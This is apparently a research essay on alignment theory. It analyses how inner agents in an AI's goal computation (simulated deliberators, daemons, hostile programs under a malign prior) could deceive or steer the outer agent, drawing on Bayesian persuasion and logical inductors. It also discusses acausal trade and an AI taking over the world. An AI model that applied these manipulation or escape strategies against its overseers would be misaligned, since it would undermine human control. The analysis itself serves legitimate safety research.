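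In their exchange, Soto asked whether simulators could alter reality so that they, rather than the real user, met the test for being closely connected to the AI. Kosoy answered that a simulation has to imitate everything the AI can see, or the evidence will rule it out. It therefore has to compute how the AI and the user respond to each other, so an attacker can't weaken the connection between them. Soto pointed out that the AI never knows every microscopic detail, so simulators could, for example, slightly delay the signals between parts of the user's brain. Kosoy thought the user would still meet the test despite a slight delay. She worried more that a simulation might represent the user so coarsely that the AI no longer recognised an agent there, and suggested that the theory might need a definition of coarse-grained agents.

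Soto also thought that attacks were too varied, and the space of hypotheses too large, for any version of PreDCA to guarantee safety. Kosoy replied that cryptographers have protocols that resist every attack within their assumptions, and said she hoped to turn her informal arguments into a theorem. Her reply shows that variety alone doesn't make a defence impossible. But cryptographers can define exactly what an attacker must not be able to do. For PreDCA, that definition has to say which minds count as the user, and Soto doubts anyone can specify this well enough.

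Soto's main worry is about the search for hypotheses. The AI has to look through an enormous number of programs to find good ones, and some may be agents that it then has to weed out by approximate methods. A similar search could produce an inner agent that exists only in the outer agent's approximation of the goal computation. An outer agent that can't simulate ten thousand years of debate might search for a simple program that predicts how such debates end. The search could return a crude imitation of the deliberators that has some of their aims but leaves out most of their reconsideration. Or it could return a program that predicts well because it wants the outer agent to keep consulting it. Neither program is part of the goal computation, so neither controls any of its true output, but either might affect the outer agent's estimate of that output.

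### From predicting data to defining a goal

Christiano's H and QACI's formula both favour simple descriptions, so the comparison of description lengths applies directly to both, but they divide control differently. H is the single simplest system that fits the recording, so a hostile program gets full control if it is even one bit shorter than the honest one, and none if it is longer. QACI instead sums over the possible locations, weighted by simplicity. If there were only one honest and one hostile location, a hostile description one bit shorter than the honest one would get two-thirds of the weight, and one ten bits longer would get about a thousandth.

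Hostile programs would also be harder to refute here than in ordinary prediction, where a false prediction counts against a program as soon as the next data arrive. Wyeth expects the simulators in that setting to lose weight as pivotal moments pass. The recording that defines H, however, is finished, and nobody will ever observe what the real person would have done with an unlimited computer. More brain data would eliminate programs that model him badly, but not one that simulates him accurately until the recording ends. The motive also carries over, since it is hard to think of a more important decision than what a superintelligent AI should maximise.

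The argument gives much less reason to worry about short programs inside a correctly identified deliberation. If H is the intended person, T runs only what he and his successors ask it to run. A civilisation in the Game of Life can then influence the output only if somebody runs it, perhaps by accident during a brute-force search, and not merely because its universe is easy to describe. Once it is running, it might avoid the problem of the invisible output tape, because the deliberators know that they have to return a number and could reveal this to the agents they simulate.

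All of this concerns which program is the simplest, but the outer agent can't settle that, so it has to treat the identity of H as uncertain. Suppose the simplest program is in fact an honest model of the intended person, but the outer agent is only 90% sure of this and gives the other 10% to a program containing strangers in a simple universe. The strangers control none of the true output, but the outer agent's guess about what they would return still gets a tenth of the weight in its estimate.

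## How could inner agents shape an estimate they never see?

The strangers in that example get a tenth of the weight in the estimate without doing anything. To influence the outer agent deliberately, inner agents would have to choose their actions with its reasoning in mind. Forum posts and comment threads contain most of the argument that they could, but nobody seems to have set it out in full. It needs five premises:

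1. The inner agents work out that they are in a goal computation.
2. They can predict how the outer agent forms its estimate.
3. The estimate depends on what they do in the tractable part.
4. They can change what they do there at an acceptable cost.
5. They gain something from this that they could not get by setting the true output.

The first four are plausible for at least some inner agents. The fifth is the weakest because it generally fails for the inner agents with the most power.

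### Knowing that somebody is guessing

The deliberators could easily work out where they are from having an unlimited computer, or from finding a readable question in a file of random data.

Other inner agents have weaker evidence that they are in a goal computation. If a deliberator simulates worlds like Earth to find colleagues, the inhabitants see an ordinary sky and learn an ordinary history. They might still grow suspicious if their physics turned out to be very simple. *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* quotes a passage in which Christiano imagines a civilisation in that position spending a tiny share of its resources on trying to get out. Even an inner agent that sees only a 1% chance of being in a goal computation may find it worthwhile to act, if acting takes few resources and the possible gain is large. An agent that suspects nothing can also change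 the estimate, but the change would serve its aims only by luck.

Predicting how the outer agent forms its estimate may take a great deal of knowledge and computing power, but a rough prediction can be enough. A faction that wants the outer agent to take some action needs to know that endorsing the action will raise the estimate, but not exactly how much. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that the inhabitants cannot compute the prior, but this objection has less force here. The outer agent is a physical machine that computes its estimate in finitely many steps, so deliberators with an unlimited computer could reproduce the estimate exactly if they knew the machine's code and data. Christiano similarly remarked, in the discussion of his proposal, that the simulated people could watch the AI reasoning about them when they decided how to reward it.

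### What gets into the estimate

Inner agents could influence the outer agent's guess about the deliberators' conclusions if the outer agent runs some of the goal computation, or deduces what the inner agents do in it. If the outer agent guessed entirely from surveys of living people, nothing the inner agents did would affect its guess.

Inner agents can then affect the outer agent's estimates about parts of the computation it never examines. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a good reasoner should, among other things, assign an unproved claim a probability based on how often similar claims are true. Suppose the outer agent has worked out that eighty of a hundred short debates favour caution. Its estimate that a long debate it can't follow will also favour caution should start near 80%. Inner agents who turned twenty of those eighty debates against caution could lower that estimate to 60%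 without changing the long debate.

Inner agents might not need to lie to shift an estimate. The forum post *All Mathematicians are Trollable* considers a reasoner that has a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and updates them by Bayes' rule whenever it sees a proof. Suppose it gives an undecided statement x a probability of 50%. No computable method can tell all provable statements from all refutable ones, so there is some theorem t to which the reasoner gives at most a 50% chance, even assuming x is true. Suppose that chance is exactly 50%, and somebody shows the reasoner a proof that x implies t. The proof is correct but isn't evidence against x, since any statement implies a true one. But the reasoner had given a 25% chance to x being true and t false, which it must now rule out. This leaves 25% for x and 50% against, so the probability of x falls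 to a third.

The odds on x have halved, and ten such proofs in a row would bring them down to about one in a thousand. The reverse trick raises the odds. The post compares this to learning about the Banach–Tarski paradox, in which the axiom of choice makes it possible to divide a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the same size as the original. Someone who hears about the paradox may come to doubt the axiom, although nobody has refuted it.

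Deliberators who chose which proofs to publish would have this power over an outer agent that read the proofs but ignored how they were selected. The natural remedy is to account for the selection. Someone who sees only red balls come out of a ball pit should conclude less about the pit if a friend is picking them on purpose. The post reports this suggestion, but its author had not found a good way to model a selective source. The author worried more that a reasoner might mislead itself by how it chose what to prove next. An outer agent choosing which parts of a goal computation to examine has the same problem, even if no inner agent is trying to deceive it.

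Sam Eisenstat later found a way to limit the damage, which is explained in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. His reasoner expects proved statements to arrive as random draws from a fixed distribution. While a statement is undecided, it might be the next draw, so its probability can't fall below the chance of drawing it. Its probability also can't rise above one minus the chance of drawing its negation. A selective source can therefore move the reasoner's beliefs only within these limits. According to a comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, the limits are loose for most statements. The chances of all possible draws add up to 1, so fewer than a hundred statements can have a floor above 1%.

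### What interfering costs

In the passage about the suspicious civilisation, Christiano argues that its inhabitants could keep the penalty very small by acting only rarely. If they interfere with a probability of 1%, the version of events in which they interfere has its weight divided by 100, a penalty of about 7 bits. He doubts that they would waste even that much. Seven bits would hardly matter in the earlier example, where the hostile program was 330 bits shorter than the honest one.

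This economy is less useful within a single deliberation, where the faction isn't competing with an honest program for weight. If the faction rigs one debate in a hundred and the outer agent gives every debate equal attention, the estimate moves by about one part in a hundred.

Deliberators with an unlimited computer also have different concerns: they don't need to save labour or computing time, but their standing with one another matters. A faction that publishes a verdict it knows to be wrong has to defend it against colleagues who have as long as they like to check it, and it may lose its say in the true output when they do. This risk deters a faction less if it expects to lose its say anyway.

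### Why not simply write the answer?

If one faction controls the deliberation to the end and wants the outer agent to launch a fast successor, it can give that action a score of 1 and every other action 0. Once the outer agent works out that this faction is in control, it will launch the successor. The faction has no reason to deceive the outer agent, since a false estimate could only lead the agent to do something the faction doesn't want. In Christiano's design, the deliberators can have very detailed control over the outer agent. He suggested that they could even encourage it to replace itself with a completely different sort of agent.

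For inner agents like these, the argument about estimates adds little to the ordinary problem of who determines the true output. The universal prior doesn't raise this difficulty, because the agents in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* want to change our predictions, and their program's output is itself a prediction. In a goal computation, an inner agent has a motive to mislead the outer agent only if it can affect the estimate more than it can affect the true output.

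A group that dominates early but loses later might shape the outer agent's estimate. Suppose the deliberation lasts ten thousand years, the outer agent can follow the first fifty, and a faction holds a majority in those fifty years but expects to lose the argument by year 300. The faction will have no say in the final answer. But the outer agent's evidence comes from the years when the faction is in charge, and an AI that acts only once, like Leake's, might act on that evidence. The faction therefore has a reason to make its position look more settled than it is, perhaps by postponing awkward debates until year 51. The outer agent can discount early majorities if it knows that they often lose, but it needs some way to learn this.

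A minority could also influence the estimate much more than the true score throughout the deliberation. Leake averages the scoring functions by weight, so a group with a tenth of the weight can change any true score by at most 0.1. But if that group writes short, clear summaries while everyone else writes monographs that take years of context to follow, the outer agent may learn most of what it knows about the deliberation from that group.

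Agents that exist only in the outer agent's approximation have the simplest motive, because they control none of the true output. Whether they would have much leverage is less clear. The forum post *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* imagines an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune and finds it easier to simulate an alien civilisation and ask for a design than to think about rockets. ("Daemon" is the forum's word for an unwanted agent inside another agent's computation.)

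In the formal version, designs are strings of bits, and a design works if a hash function turns it into a string that starts with 100 zeros. Hash functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to run backwards, so finding a working design by trial and error would take about 2^100 attempts. A design is treacherous if its own first bit is 1. The aliens know two working designs, one treacherous and one not, and offer only the treacherous one. The agent checks that the design works and accepts it, because it prefers reaching Neptune with a treacherous rocket to not reaching Neptune.

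The aliens have leverage only because they know two strings that the agent doesn't. If the agent knew both, it would ignore their offer and pick the other design. According to the post, the agent should in principle be able to learn the strings, because it is running the simulation in which the aliens think. One reader agreed that the agent could probably extract the information, but suspected that doing so would conflict with running efficiently. That seems a serious problem for the agent, which uses an approximation because it is short of computing power.

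Another post, *Open question*, asks whether the smallest circuit that performs a task could contain a daemon. If the daemon reasons about whether to predict well, a designer could replace that reasoning with the answer "yes". The circuit would be smaller, and the daemon could no longer decide to predict badly. This gives some hope that very small approximations would contain no such agents, but the post doesn't prove it and allows that the smallest circuit might contain a daemon. An outer agent with limited time would also have to settle for a reasonably good approximation, which might not be the smallest.

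### Deliberators who want to be predictable

Well-meaning deliberators who control the true output may also want to shape the estimate, because the outer agent might act long before it can work out what they would conclude. They can do this without deceiving it, by making their conclusions easier to predict.

The inner agents could, for example, settle the most urgent questions in the first few years, the period the outer agent has the best chance of following. They could also agree at the start to give a score of 0 to any action that prevents the outer agent from changing course later, and bind their successors to this rule. An outer agent that could follow only the founding of their institutions would then know not to take such an action. This is as much acausal influence as a hostile faction's verdict would be, because the inner agents choose the rule based on how the outer agent will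 reason about it.

The drawback of a simple rule is that it will sometimes be wrong. In a series of choices between two actions, full reflection might favour each action half the time. An outer agent that can't tell which action is favoured in a given case will choose correctly half the time. If the deliberators adopt a simple rule that agrees with full reflection in 90% of cases, and promise to score by it, the outer agent can apply the rule immediately and be right 90% of the time by the standard of full reflection. But it will keep making the other 10% of choices wrongly even when it has become powerful enough to follow the whole discussion, because the deliberators have given up the chance to correct them. Institutions that let early deliberators bind later ones are also open to abuse, since a faction with a temporary majority could use them to control the true output permanently.

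### A verdict that is sometimes rigged

A made-up example can show how far a faction could steer an outer agent that knows about the faction and reasons without mistakes. Action A is certain to have a true score of 0.7. Action B has a true score of either 1 or 0, with equal chance. The outer agent can't work out which, but it can work out the deliberators' interim verdict on B. With probability 1 − q, the verdict is honest and endorses B only if B's true score is 1. With probability q, it comes from a faction that always endorses B.

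Without a verdict, the outer agent expects 0.5 from B and chooses A. A good B always gets an endorsement, and a bad one gets it with probability q. By Bayes' rule, an endorsed B is good with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5q) = 1/(1 + q). The outer agent chooses B after an endorsement if this probability is at least 0.7, and otherwise chooses A.

| q | Chance that an endorsed B is good | How often the outer agent chooses B | How often it chooses B wrongly | Average true score |
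|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0% | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 60% | 10% | 0.78 |
| 3/7 | 0.70 | 71% | 21% | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0% | 0% | 0.70 |

At q = 0.2, the faction gets the outer agent to choose B in an extra 10% of all cases, and the choice is wrong every time. As a result, the outer agent does 0.07 worse on average than it would with no faction. It still does better by heeding the verdicts, because if it ignored them it would always choose A and average only 0.70. Above q = 3/7, it ignores endorsements, and the faction loses all its influence.

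Garrabrant and colleagues call a reasoner well calibrated if the things it gives probability p happen about a proportion p of the time. The outer agent in this example is perfectly calibrated, since B is good 83% of the time when the agent is 83% confident that B is good. Calibration limits how far the faction can shift the outer agent's estimate, but the faction still changes what the outer agent does within that limit.

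Economists have a general explanation for this. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as often as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run but must report the result honestly. His best investigation incriminates all of the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent. (This fraction appears in both examples by coincidence.) It therefore incriminates 60% of defendants, exactly half of whom are guilty. The judge convicts them all, even though she knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get this result.

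Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayesian reasoning requires only that the judge's beliefs after the report average to her belief before it. In the example, 60% of reports leave her at a half and 40% leave her at zero, which averages to 30%. The prosecutor can produce any distribution of beliefs with that average, and he gains by making as many of them as possible just high enough for a conviction. The judge gains nothing, because she reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, as she would if she acquitted everyone. The outer agent also gains nothing when q = 3/7, but at lower values of q the honest verdicts still leave it better off.

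Also unlike the prosecutor, the faction only sometimes controls what the outer agent sees. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies this situation. In its main example, a head of state commissions a report from the central bank to persuade a firm to invest. The bank either carries out the report as announced or, with some probability, releases whatever message the leader wants, and the firm can't tell which has happened. If the leader interferes a third of the time, her best plan is to commission a completely honest report and always substitute good news when she can. Good news then means a 3/4 chance that the economy is good (1/(1 + q) with q = 1/3), which is just enough for the firm to make a large investment. If interference is any more likely, she can't get a large investment.

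Lipnowski and colleagues also found that distrust can help the receiver. When the bank is fully independent, the leader commissions a vaguer report, and the firm does no better than with no report. When the firm suspects interference, the leader has to commission a more informative report to persuade it, and the firm's average profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3. Similarly, a faction inside a goal computation might have to reveal more of the truth if it knows that the outer agent distrusts it.

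A faction might also do better by endorsing bad Bs less often. If q is 0.6, always endorsing B gains it nothing. If it endorsed only five-sevenths of the bad Bs it judged, a bad B would get an endorsement with probability 3/7 overall, and the outer agent would follow endorsements again. But each time the faction judged a bad B, it would have an incentive to endorse it. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume this problem away by not letting the prosecutor distort the result. Inner agents might solve it because they are programs, so the outer agent may be able to work out the rule they follow. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows that ordinary senders can sometimes do without a binding promise too, by repeating an experiment and disclosing exactly one outcome.

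These models cover only influence through information. Kamenica (2019) treats payments and threats as a separate way to influence behaviour, and inner agents who could make offers or threats would have that option too.

The calculation also assumes that the outer agent knows q. A judge can learn from earlier cases how often an investigation incriminates the innocent, but an outer agent that acts only once never finds out whether B was good. If it believed q was 0.2 when it was actually 0.6, it would choose B after every endorsement and average 0.64, which is worse than ignoring the verdicts.

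## How much knowledge and computing power would the inner agents need?

Inner agents can influence the outer agent through information only if they know something it doesn't. If the outer agent could work out for itself whether B was good, it would have no use for a faction's verdict. It seems odd that inner agents could know more than the outer agent about anything, since they exist only in a computation that it is carrying out. To make sense of this, the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor built the rocket example on a small formal model.

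In the model, agent A wants to reach Neptune and simulates agent B, the alien adviser. A rocket design r has a degree of success s(r) and a degree of treachery t(r), each between 0 and 1. A's utility is s(r) − 0.1t(r) and B's is s(r) + 0.1t(r), so both mainly want the rocket to arrive. A starts with knowledge of facts Y, and B knows facts Z. B writes a message M, A reads it by running the simulation, and A then picks a design.

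Suppose that A can also see Z. It should then choose the r that maximises

E[s(r) − 0.1t(r) | Y, Z].

M doesn't appear in this formula because B worked M out from Z, so M adds no information to Z. A would choose the same design whatever B sent, so B can't influence the choice. This result assumes that A can draw every conclusion from Z that B can. If Z were just the axioms of arithmetic, both agents would have the same facts, but the better mathematician could still tell the other something it hadn't worked out.

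In the hash version, Y is empty and Z contains two working designs: r₀, which is harmless, and r₁, which is treacherous.

| What A does | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Builds r₀ | 1 | 1 |
| Builds r₁ | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Builds nothing | 0 | 0 |

B sends r₁, whose hash has the required 100 zeros. At a billion tries per second, A would need about 40 trillion years to find r₀, so it settles for 0.9.

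Whoever does the search can also choose among the solutions, and choosing a treacherous one makes the search no harder. Half of all strings start with a 1, so searching only those should take about as many tries as searching all strings. The searcher could also fix many more bits. If designs are 300 bits long, about 2^200 of them work. B could set the first 100 bits however it liked, and about 2^100 working designs would remain, no harder to find than before. A could not learn from its check for zeros what those 100 bits were for.

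Nobody has proved that such searches have to be hard. Many results in computer science used to rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that solving the logic puzzle 3-SAT takes time exponential in its number of variables, n. An OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a faster algorithm. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, gives its running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). The faster algorithm doesn't help A, because an ordinary hash function written as a 3-SAT puzzle has thousands of variables. At n = 10,000 that expression exceeds 10^1,400, while plain guessing takes about 10^30 tries. It is still unknown whether P equals NP, meaning roughly whether every puzzle whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. If P equals NP, and the solution method is fast in practice, A could find r₀ by itself and B would lose its leverage.

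### Who pays for the knowledge?

The model gives Z to B, but in a real simulation somebody has to compute it. If B searched for r₁ by trial and error, A would have to carry out all 2^100 tries to simulate B, and might as well do the search itself. Agents in the outer agent's approximation therefore can't gain an advantage over the outer agent by brute force. They know only what somebody built into the program or what the outer agent has already computed.

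The inner agents can still have an advantage if the outer agent has spent computing power on knowledge that it can't read. The owner of a trained neural network, for example, can copy every number in it without knowing what it has learned. In the discussion of Taylor's model, one reader imagined a problem that an agent could solve properly in about 2^n steps, and an opaque algorithm that approximates the solution in n² steps with a small but unknown bias. For n = 100, that is about 10^30 steps against 10,000. The agent has a strong reason to use the shortcut, but also some reason to treat it as hostile. The answer was that the agent must have grounds for believing that the shortcut works, and that those grounds would probably let it learn whatever facts the shortcut relies on. The reader agreed, but thought that learning those facts might be as slow as solving the problem properly.

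*Open question* gives a little more reason for hope. A smaller circuit inside an unwanted agent does the agent's useful work, so a designer might be able to keep that circuit and discard the rest. But the post considers the smallest possible circuit, which in effect means trying every way of extracting the information, and an outer agent with a deadline can't do that.

Taylor later qualified her view in *maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti daemon immune system*. She still thinks an ideal agent can learn what its subagents know in some cases, but probably not in all. If so, an agent that used its computing power as efficiently as possible would contain some hostile parts and use some of its resources to guard against them. A reader of that post thought it more likely that a well-built mind never develops sophisticated agents, and observed that the low-level parts of the human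 visual system don't seem to attempt takeovers. That observation is some evidence that useful computation can do without agents, but it is weaker evidence about approximations of a debate, because a debate involves a group of people with plans.

### Traders who know before the market does

Logical inductors, whose beliefs are market prices, have a version of the same problem. Taylor points out that a trader can work out a fact about some computation before the inductor does, and that the inductor can at first use that fact only through the trades, which play the part of M. For example, if a trader works out that a program will return an even number, it buys shares in "the output is even" and the price goes up. This improves the inductor's belief, but the price doesn't show how the trader reached its conclusion.

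A trader could mislead the inductor only by buying overpriced shares, and when the theorem prover settled the statement, it would lose its stake to the traders who had bet against it. Garrabrant and colleagues rely on such losses to make prices good in the long run. With a goal computation, however, the most important statement is about the true output, and the theorem prover will not settle it in any realistic time. The misleading trader's money would stay tied up in its shares, but no proof would show that it was wrong. It could earn the money by betting accurately on easier statements and then spend it on this one, and the error might last until better-informed traders had enough money to correct it. Most traders would not do this, because nothing in the market gives a program an interest in what happens outside it. The danger comes from the occasional trader that contains an agent with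 such an interest.

A trader with much more computing time than the inductor allows for has only a temporary advantage. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* proves that neither polynomial-time nor exponential-time traders can exploit an ordinary inductor's prices if we look only at days numbered 2^(2^n). Those days are 4, 16, 256, 65,536, 4,294,967,296, then about 1.8 × 10^19, and so on. An outer agent that had to act in its first few thousand days would have very few prices with this protection.

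### Predicting a prior that nobody can compute

Inner agents also need some idea of how the outer agent will react to them. The objection that simulated civilisations can't compute the universal prior raises the general question of how well agents must be able to predict a process to steer it from inside.

According to the critic, if the decision-makers whom the civilisation hopes to influence use the real prior, their world can do things that no computer can, so the civilisation can't simulate it. If they use a computable substitute, the civilisation may be able to simulate their world, but someone has to show that influence over the substitute comes with influence over the prior.

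The critic doubted that the inhabitants could both calculate a prior and influence it, partly because of speed. If a civilisation simulates a world whose forecaster is simulating that civilisation, the copy inside the forecaster will run slowly. Suppose it runs at a thousandth of the speed. When the civilisation is a million years old, its copy is a thousand years old. If the forecaster reads off a prediction then, the civilisation learns about a choice it made 999,000 years ago. A sensible forecaster would also prefer programs that answer quickly, and a program that has to simulate a universe full of irrelevant galaxies is extremely slow. So the inhabitants might be unable to calculate the universal prior even if they influence it, and unable to influence the practical substitutes that they can calculate.

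A more general doubt underlies both points. An agent that is one of the candidates in a search has to predict the search in order to steer it. But if the agent could predict it accurately, nobody would need to run the search, because they could ask the agent instead.

The main reply was that people often influence processes they can't reproduce. One of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals the officials trust and where the other nine experts are weak, without recreating the government or the other experts. Similarly, a hostile program only needs to make the relevant prediction more efficiently than the procedure it is trying to fool. The reply's proponent conceded that a procedure that already used its computing power perfectly couldn't be fooled this way, but few real algorithms are that efficient.

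One reader objected that the other nine experts can also scheme, which makes the situation a game that the best player may still win. Another compared it to a contest in which each participant gets different measurements of the same pyramid and has to find its volume. Anyone good at geometry can tell who has enough information for an exact answer without imagining what the others are thinking. The comparison works only if everyone is perfect at geometry, because predicting someone's mistakes requires knowing something about their mind.

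The critic also worried that errors would build up. An approximate forecaster inside a simulation contains cruder simulations, which contain cruder forecasters, and nobody has shown that the errors stay small at every level. The reply was that chess programs face a similar regress, since each player thinks about the other's thinking, and that they play quite well even if they treat the deeper layers as random moves. This shows that crude models of an opponent can be useful. But programmers could confirm that the shortcut works in chess by trying it in many games, while a civilisation that misjudged a forecaster in another universe would never find out. The objection therefore still counts against confident versions of the malign-prior argument.

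### Deliberators who can run the outer agent

In Christiano's 2012 design, the deliberators wouldn't need to approximate the outer agent, because T could run it exactly if they knew its code and data. In the discussion of *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, one reader suggested giving T an instruction that solves the halting problem, mainly so that the simulated person couldn't hang the terminal by accident. With that instruction, the deliberators could calculate the universal prior as precisely as they liked, so the objection about uncomputability wouldn't apply to them.

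But computing power doesn't supply information. The person in Christiano's design remembers the world as it was when somebody recorded his brain. He may never have seen the outer agent's code, and he hasn't seen what its sensors picked up after the recording. Suppose he is missing 1,000 bits of relevant information. T can run all 2^1,000 versions of the outer agent that fit what he knows, but he can't use it to find out which of them exists. He can, however, look for a rule that would work on nearly all of them. If 99% of the plausible versions would respond to a ban on irreversible actions by avoiding such actions, he hardly needs to know which one he is dealing with. He would need to know much more to get a particular machine to take a particular action on a particular day.

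The outer agent's own limits matter at least as much. A reader in the same discussion proposed replacing the brain recording in the goal's definition with a cryptographic hash of it, and having the definition recover the recording by brute force. The deliberators would be the same people with the same unlimited computer, and the true output wouldn't change. But unless the outer agent could break the hash, it couldn't learn from the definition alone even that these people would disapprove of torture. Another participant answered that the AI could use living humans' models of one another, or ask. The reader wondered what it would ask, since nobody knows how to define torture formally. Even if asking worked, the AI wouldn't learn from it what the deliberators had decided with the AI in mind.

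The same limit applies to rocket designs. Deliberators with T could find r₁ at once and announce it, but the outer agent would have to do the search itself to work out what they had announced. So only agents that the outer agent actually runs, and that already have the knowledge, have B's kind of leverage. The deliberators can use their unlimited computer to choose their actions extremely well, but those actions affect the outer agent's estimate only if the outer agent, a much weaker reasoner, can predict them.

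### When each side models the other

The outer agent has limited computing power, so it can't endlessly model deliberators who are running a copy of it modelling them. Suppose it can run 10^30 steps in total. Barring some shortcut, an exact simulation of the outer agent also takes at least 10^30 steps, so the outer agent can't follow that simulation to the end and also do everything else it has to do. It can work out that the deliberators are about to find out what it does, but then it has to guess how they will respond.

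If the inner agents are determined to do the opposite of whatever the outer agent predicts, the outer agent can't make a definite guess and can do no better than give each option a probability of 50%. One participant in the debate about the universal prior suspected that this would happen generally, and that any message sent through a prediction of oneself would come out as noise. Another replied that most situations aren't like that. If there are 2^100 possible actions and only two of them would still be chosen by an agent that knew they had been predicted, then narrowing the possibilities down to those two conveys 99 bits. The first participant still saw no way to tell which of the two it would be.

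Agents can also reason about each other without running each other. Suppose a program cooperates if it finds a proof, below some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate. Löb's theorem explains how two copies of this program can both find a proof even though each one's choice depends on the other's. According to the theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the theorem to reasoners with limited time and memory, so programs of this sort can cooperate when their proof searches are long enough. An outer agent and some deliberators could in principle cooperate in the same way. But proving something about a program a few lines long is much easier than proving something about a society of simulated humans, so the humans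 would probably have to hand the decision to a simple program first.

### Why it can pay to be the weaker reasoner

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor offers you a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. The opaque box contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. In a variant called "agent simulates predictor", which *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* credits to Gary Drescher, you have more computing power than the predictor. You simulate it to find out what is in the opaque box, then take both boxes, since that gets you an extra $1,000 either way. The predictor can't simulate you, but it can tell from the way you reason that you will take both boxes whatever you find, so it leaves the opaque box empty. You get $1,000, while someone who couldn't run the simulation and took only the opaque box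 would have got $1 million.

In Vladimir Slepnev's formal model of this imbalance, one side has more computing power and the other has stronger axioms, which can prove that the first side's axioms never lead to a false conclusion. *agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* works through both arrangements with idealised machines. If the agent has the stronger axioms, it can trust the predictor, prove that taking one box will earn it $1 million, and take one box. If the agent instead has greater deductive power, the predictor proves that the agent takes both boxes in either case and leaves the opaque one empty.

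The usual remedy is to choose a policy and stick to it whatever you learn. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* compares this to keeping secrets. If you behave the same way whether or not you have a secret, nobody can infer it from your behaviour, which can be worth some social awkwardness. Sticking to a policy regardless of facts you have calculated, rather than observed, is one of the two obstacles in the post's title.

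Deliberators who can run the outer agent are in the position of the powerful agent, and the outer agent is the predictor. It can predict how they will score it if they follow a simple rule whatever the simulation shows, but not if they look at exactly what it did and then decide case by case, because it can't follow that calculation. They can still use T beforehand to compare how the outer agent would respond to thousands of rules. Sticking to the chosen rule should be easier than turning down $1,000, because they lose nothing by giving a high score, although some of them may dislike giving a score they think is undeserved.

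The outer agent can also gain by committing to a policy in advance. Taylor's result for the hash example assumes that both agents use causal decision theory, so A takes the best design on offer. Suppose instead that A always rejects designs that start with a 1, and that B can predict this. B would get a utility of 0 from offering r₁ and 1 from offering r₀, so it offers r₀, and A's utility rises from 0.9 to 1. The rule works because of B's superior ability to predict A. But if B is the one with a fixed rule, and offers only r₁ or nothing, then an A that knows this does best to accept r₁. If both have fixed rules, they don't agree on a design and nobody gets to Neptune.

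A's rule is also unusually easy to apply, because A can detect treachery by reading one bit. In a real rocket, the treacherous part might be a few lines of code in a robot's control system, and an agent that needed help to design the rocket might not be able to find them.

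## Is this a form of acausal trade?

Agents that can predict each other may be able to trade without communicating. The LessWrong wiki's article *acausal trade* defines this as two agents each benefiting by predicting what the other wants and doing it, even if neither can affect the other or has direct evidence that the other exists. Acausal influence can be one-way, but a trade benefits both agents.

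In the article's example, one agent mainly needs time and another mainly needs space. Suppose the first wants a clock to run for as long as possible, but lives in a vast universe that will soon end. The second wants to build the largest possible sculpture, but lives in a cramped universe that will last for ages. Each can use its resources to get 1 unit of what it wants, or to give the other 10 units of what the other wants. Each gets 10 units if they serve each other, but only 1 if they both serve themselves. But whatever the other agent does, each gets 1 more unit by serving itself, so an agent that considers only what its choice will cause serves itself.

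Now suppose each agent predicts the other accurately and helps only if it expects help in return. An agent that planned to back out would get 1, because the other would predict this and not help. The partner also has to exist. Stuart Armstrong's *Acausal trade* models this with agents in separate rooms who never meet and who each exist only with some probability. If the first agent thinks a willing partner exists with probability p, helping is worth 10p and keeping its resources is worth 1, so it should help if p is above 10%.

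### A utopia for a number

In the 2012 discussion of Christiano's proposal, Wei Dai suggested viewing it as an acausal trade. The AI can act in our world but cares only about a number in an abstract computation. The people in the computation set that number and care a great deal about our world, but they can't act in it. If all goes well, the AI turns our world into a utopia and they return a high number. Leake's AI is in a similar position, and its designers never even tell it that its mathematical problem refers to our world.

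Dai connected this with an older idea of Rolf Nelson's for deterring unfriendly AIs. People who succeeded in building a friendly AI could simulate unfriendly ones and reward any that spared humanity. An unfriendly AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation would have a reason to leave humans something. Earlier discussions assumed that humans would get only a small share of the world this way. Dai asked whether designers could get almost the entire universe by choosing the AI's goal and decision algorithm carefully. He called the result an "instrumentally friendly AI", meaning one that doesn't share human values but treats people well because that is the best way to achieve its own goals. People might therefore build one on purpose.

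The share could be so large because providing a number takes few resources. A 2025 forum post, *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, points out that anyone who wants a paperclip-maximising AI to leave room for happy humans has to make more paperclips for it somewhere else. The trade therefore leaves fewer happy humans in total. Christiano's AI has no competing use for our world, except that it might want computing power to improve its estimate.

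A goal computation also makes it easier to know whom to trade with. In a reply to *Karma Tests*, David Matolcsi called this the crucial question for any trade with simulators. An AI that suspects it is in a simulation doesn't know whether the simulators care about humans, octopuses or rocks. The outer agent may also be unsure who controls its goal computation. But whoever does can reward it, whatever the designers intended, though it still has to work out what they want. One participant in the 2012 discussion expected an AI that understood its position to take over the world without destroying it, and worried more that an AI with realistic computing power wouldn't do anything.

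### Payment that depends on conduct

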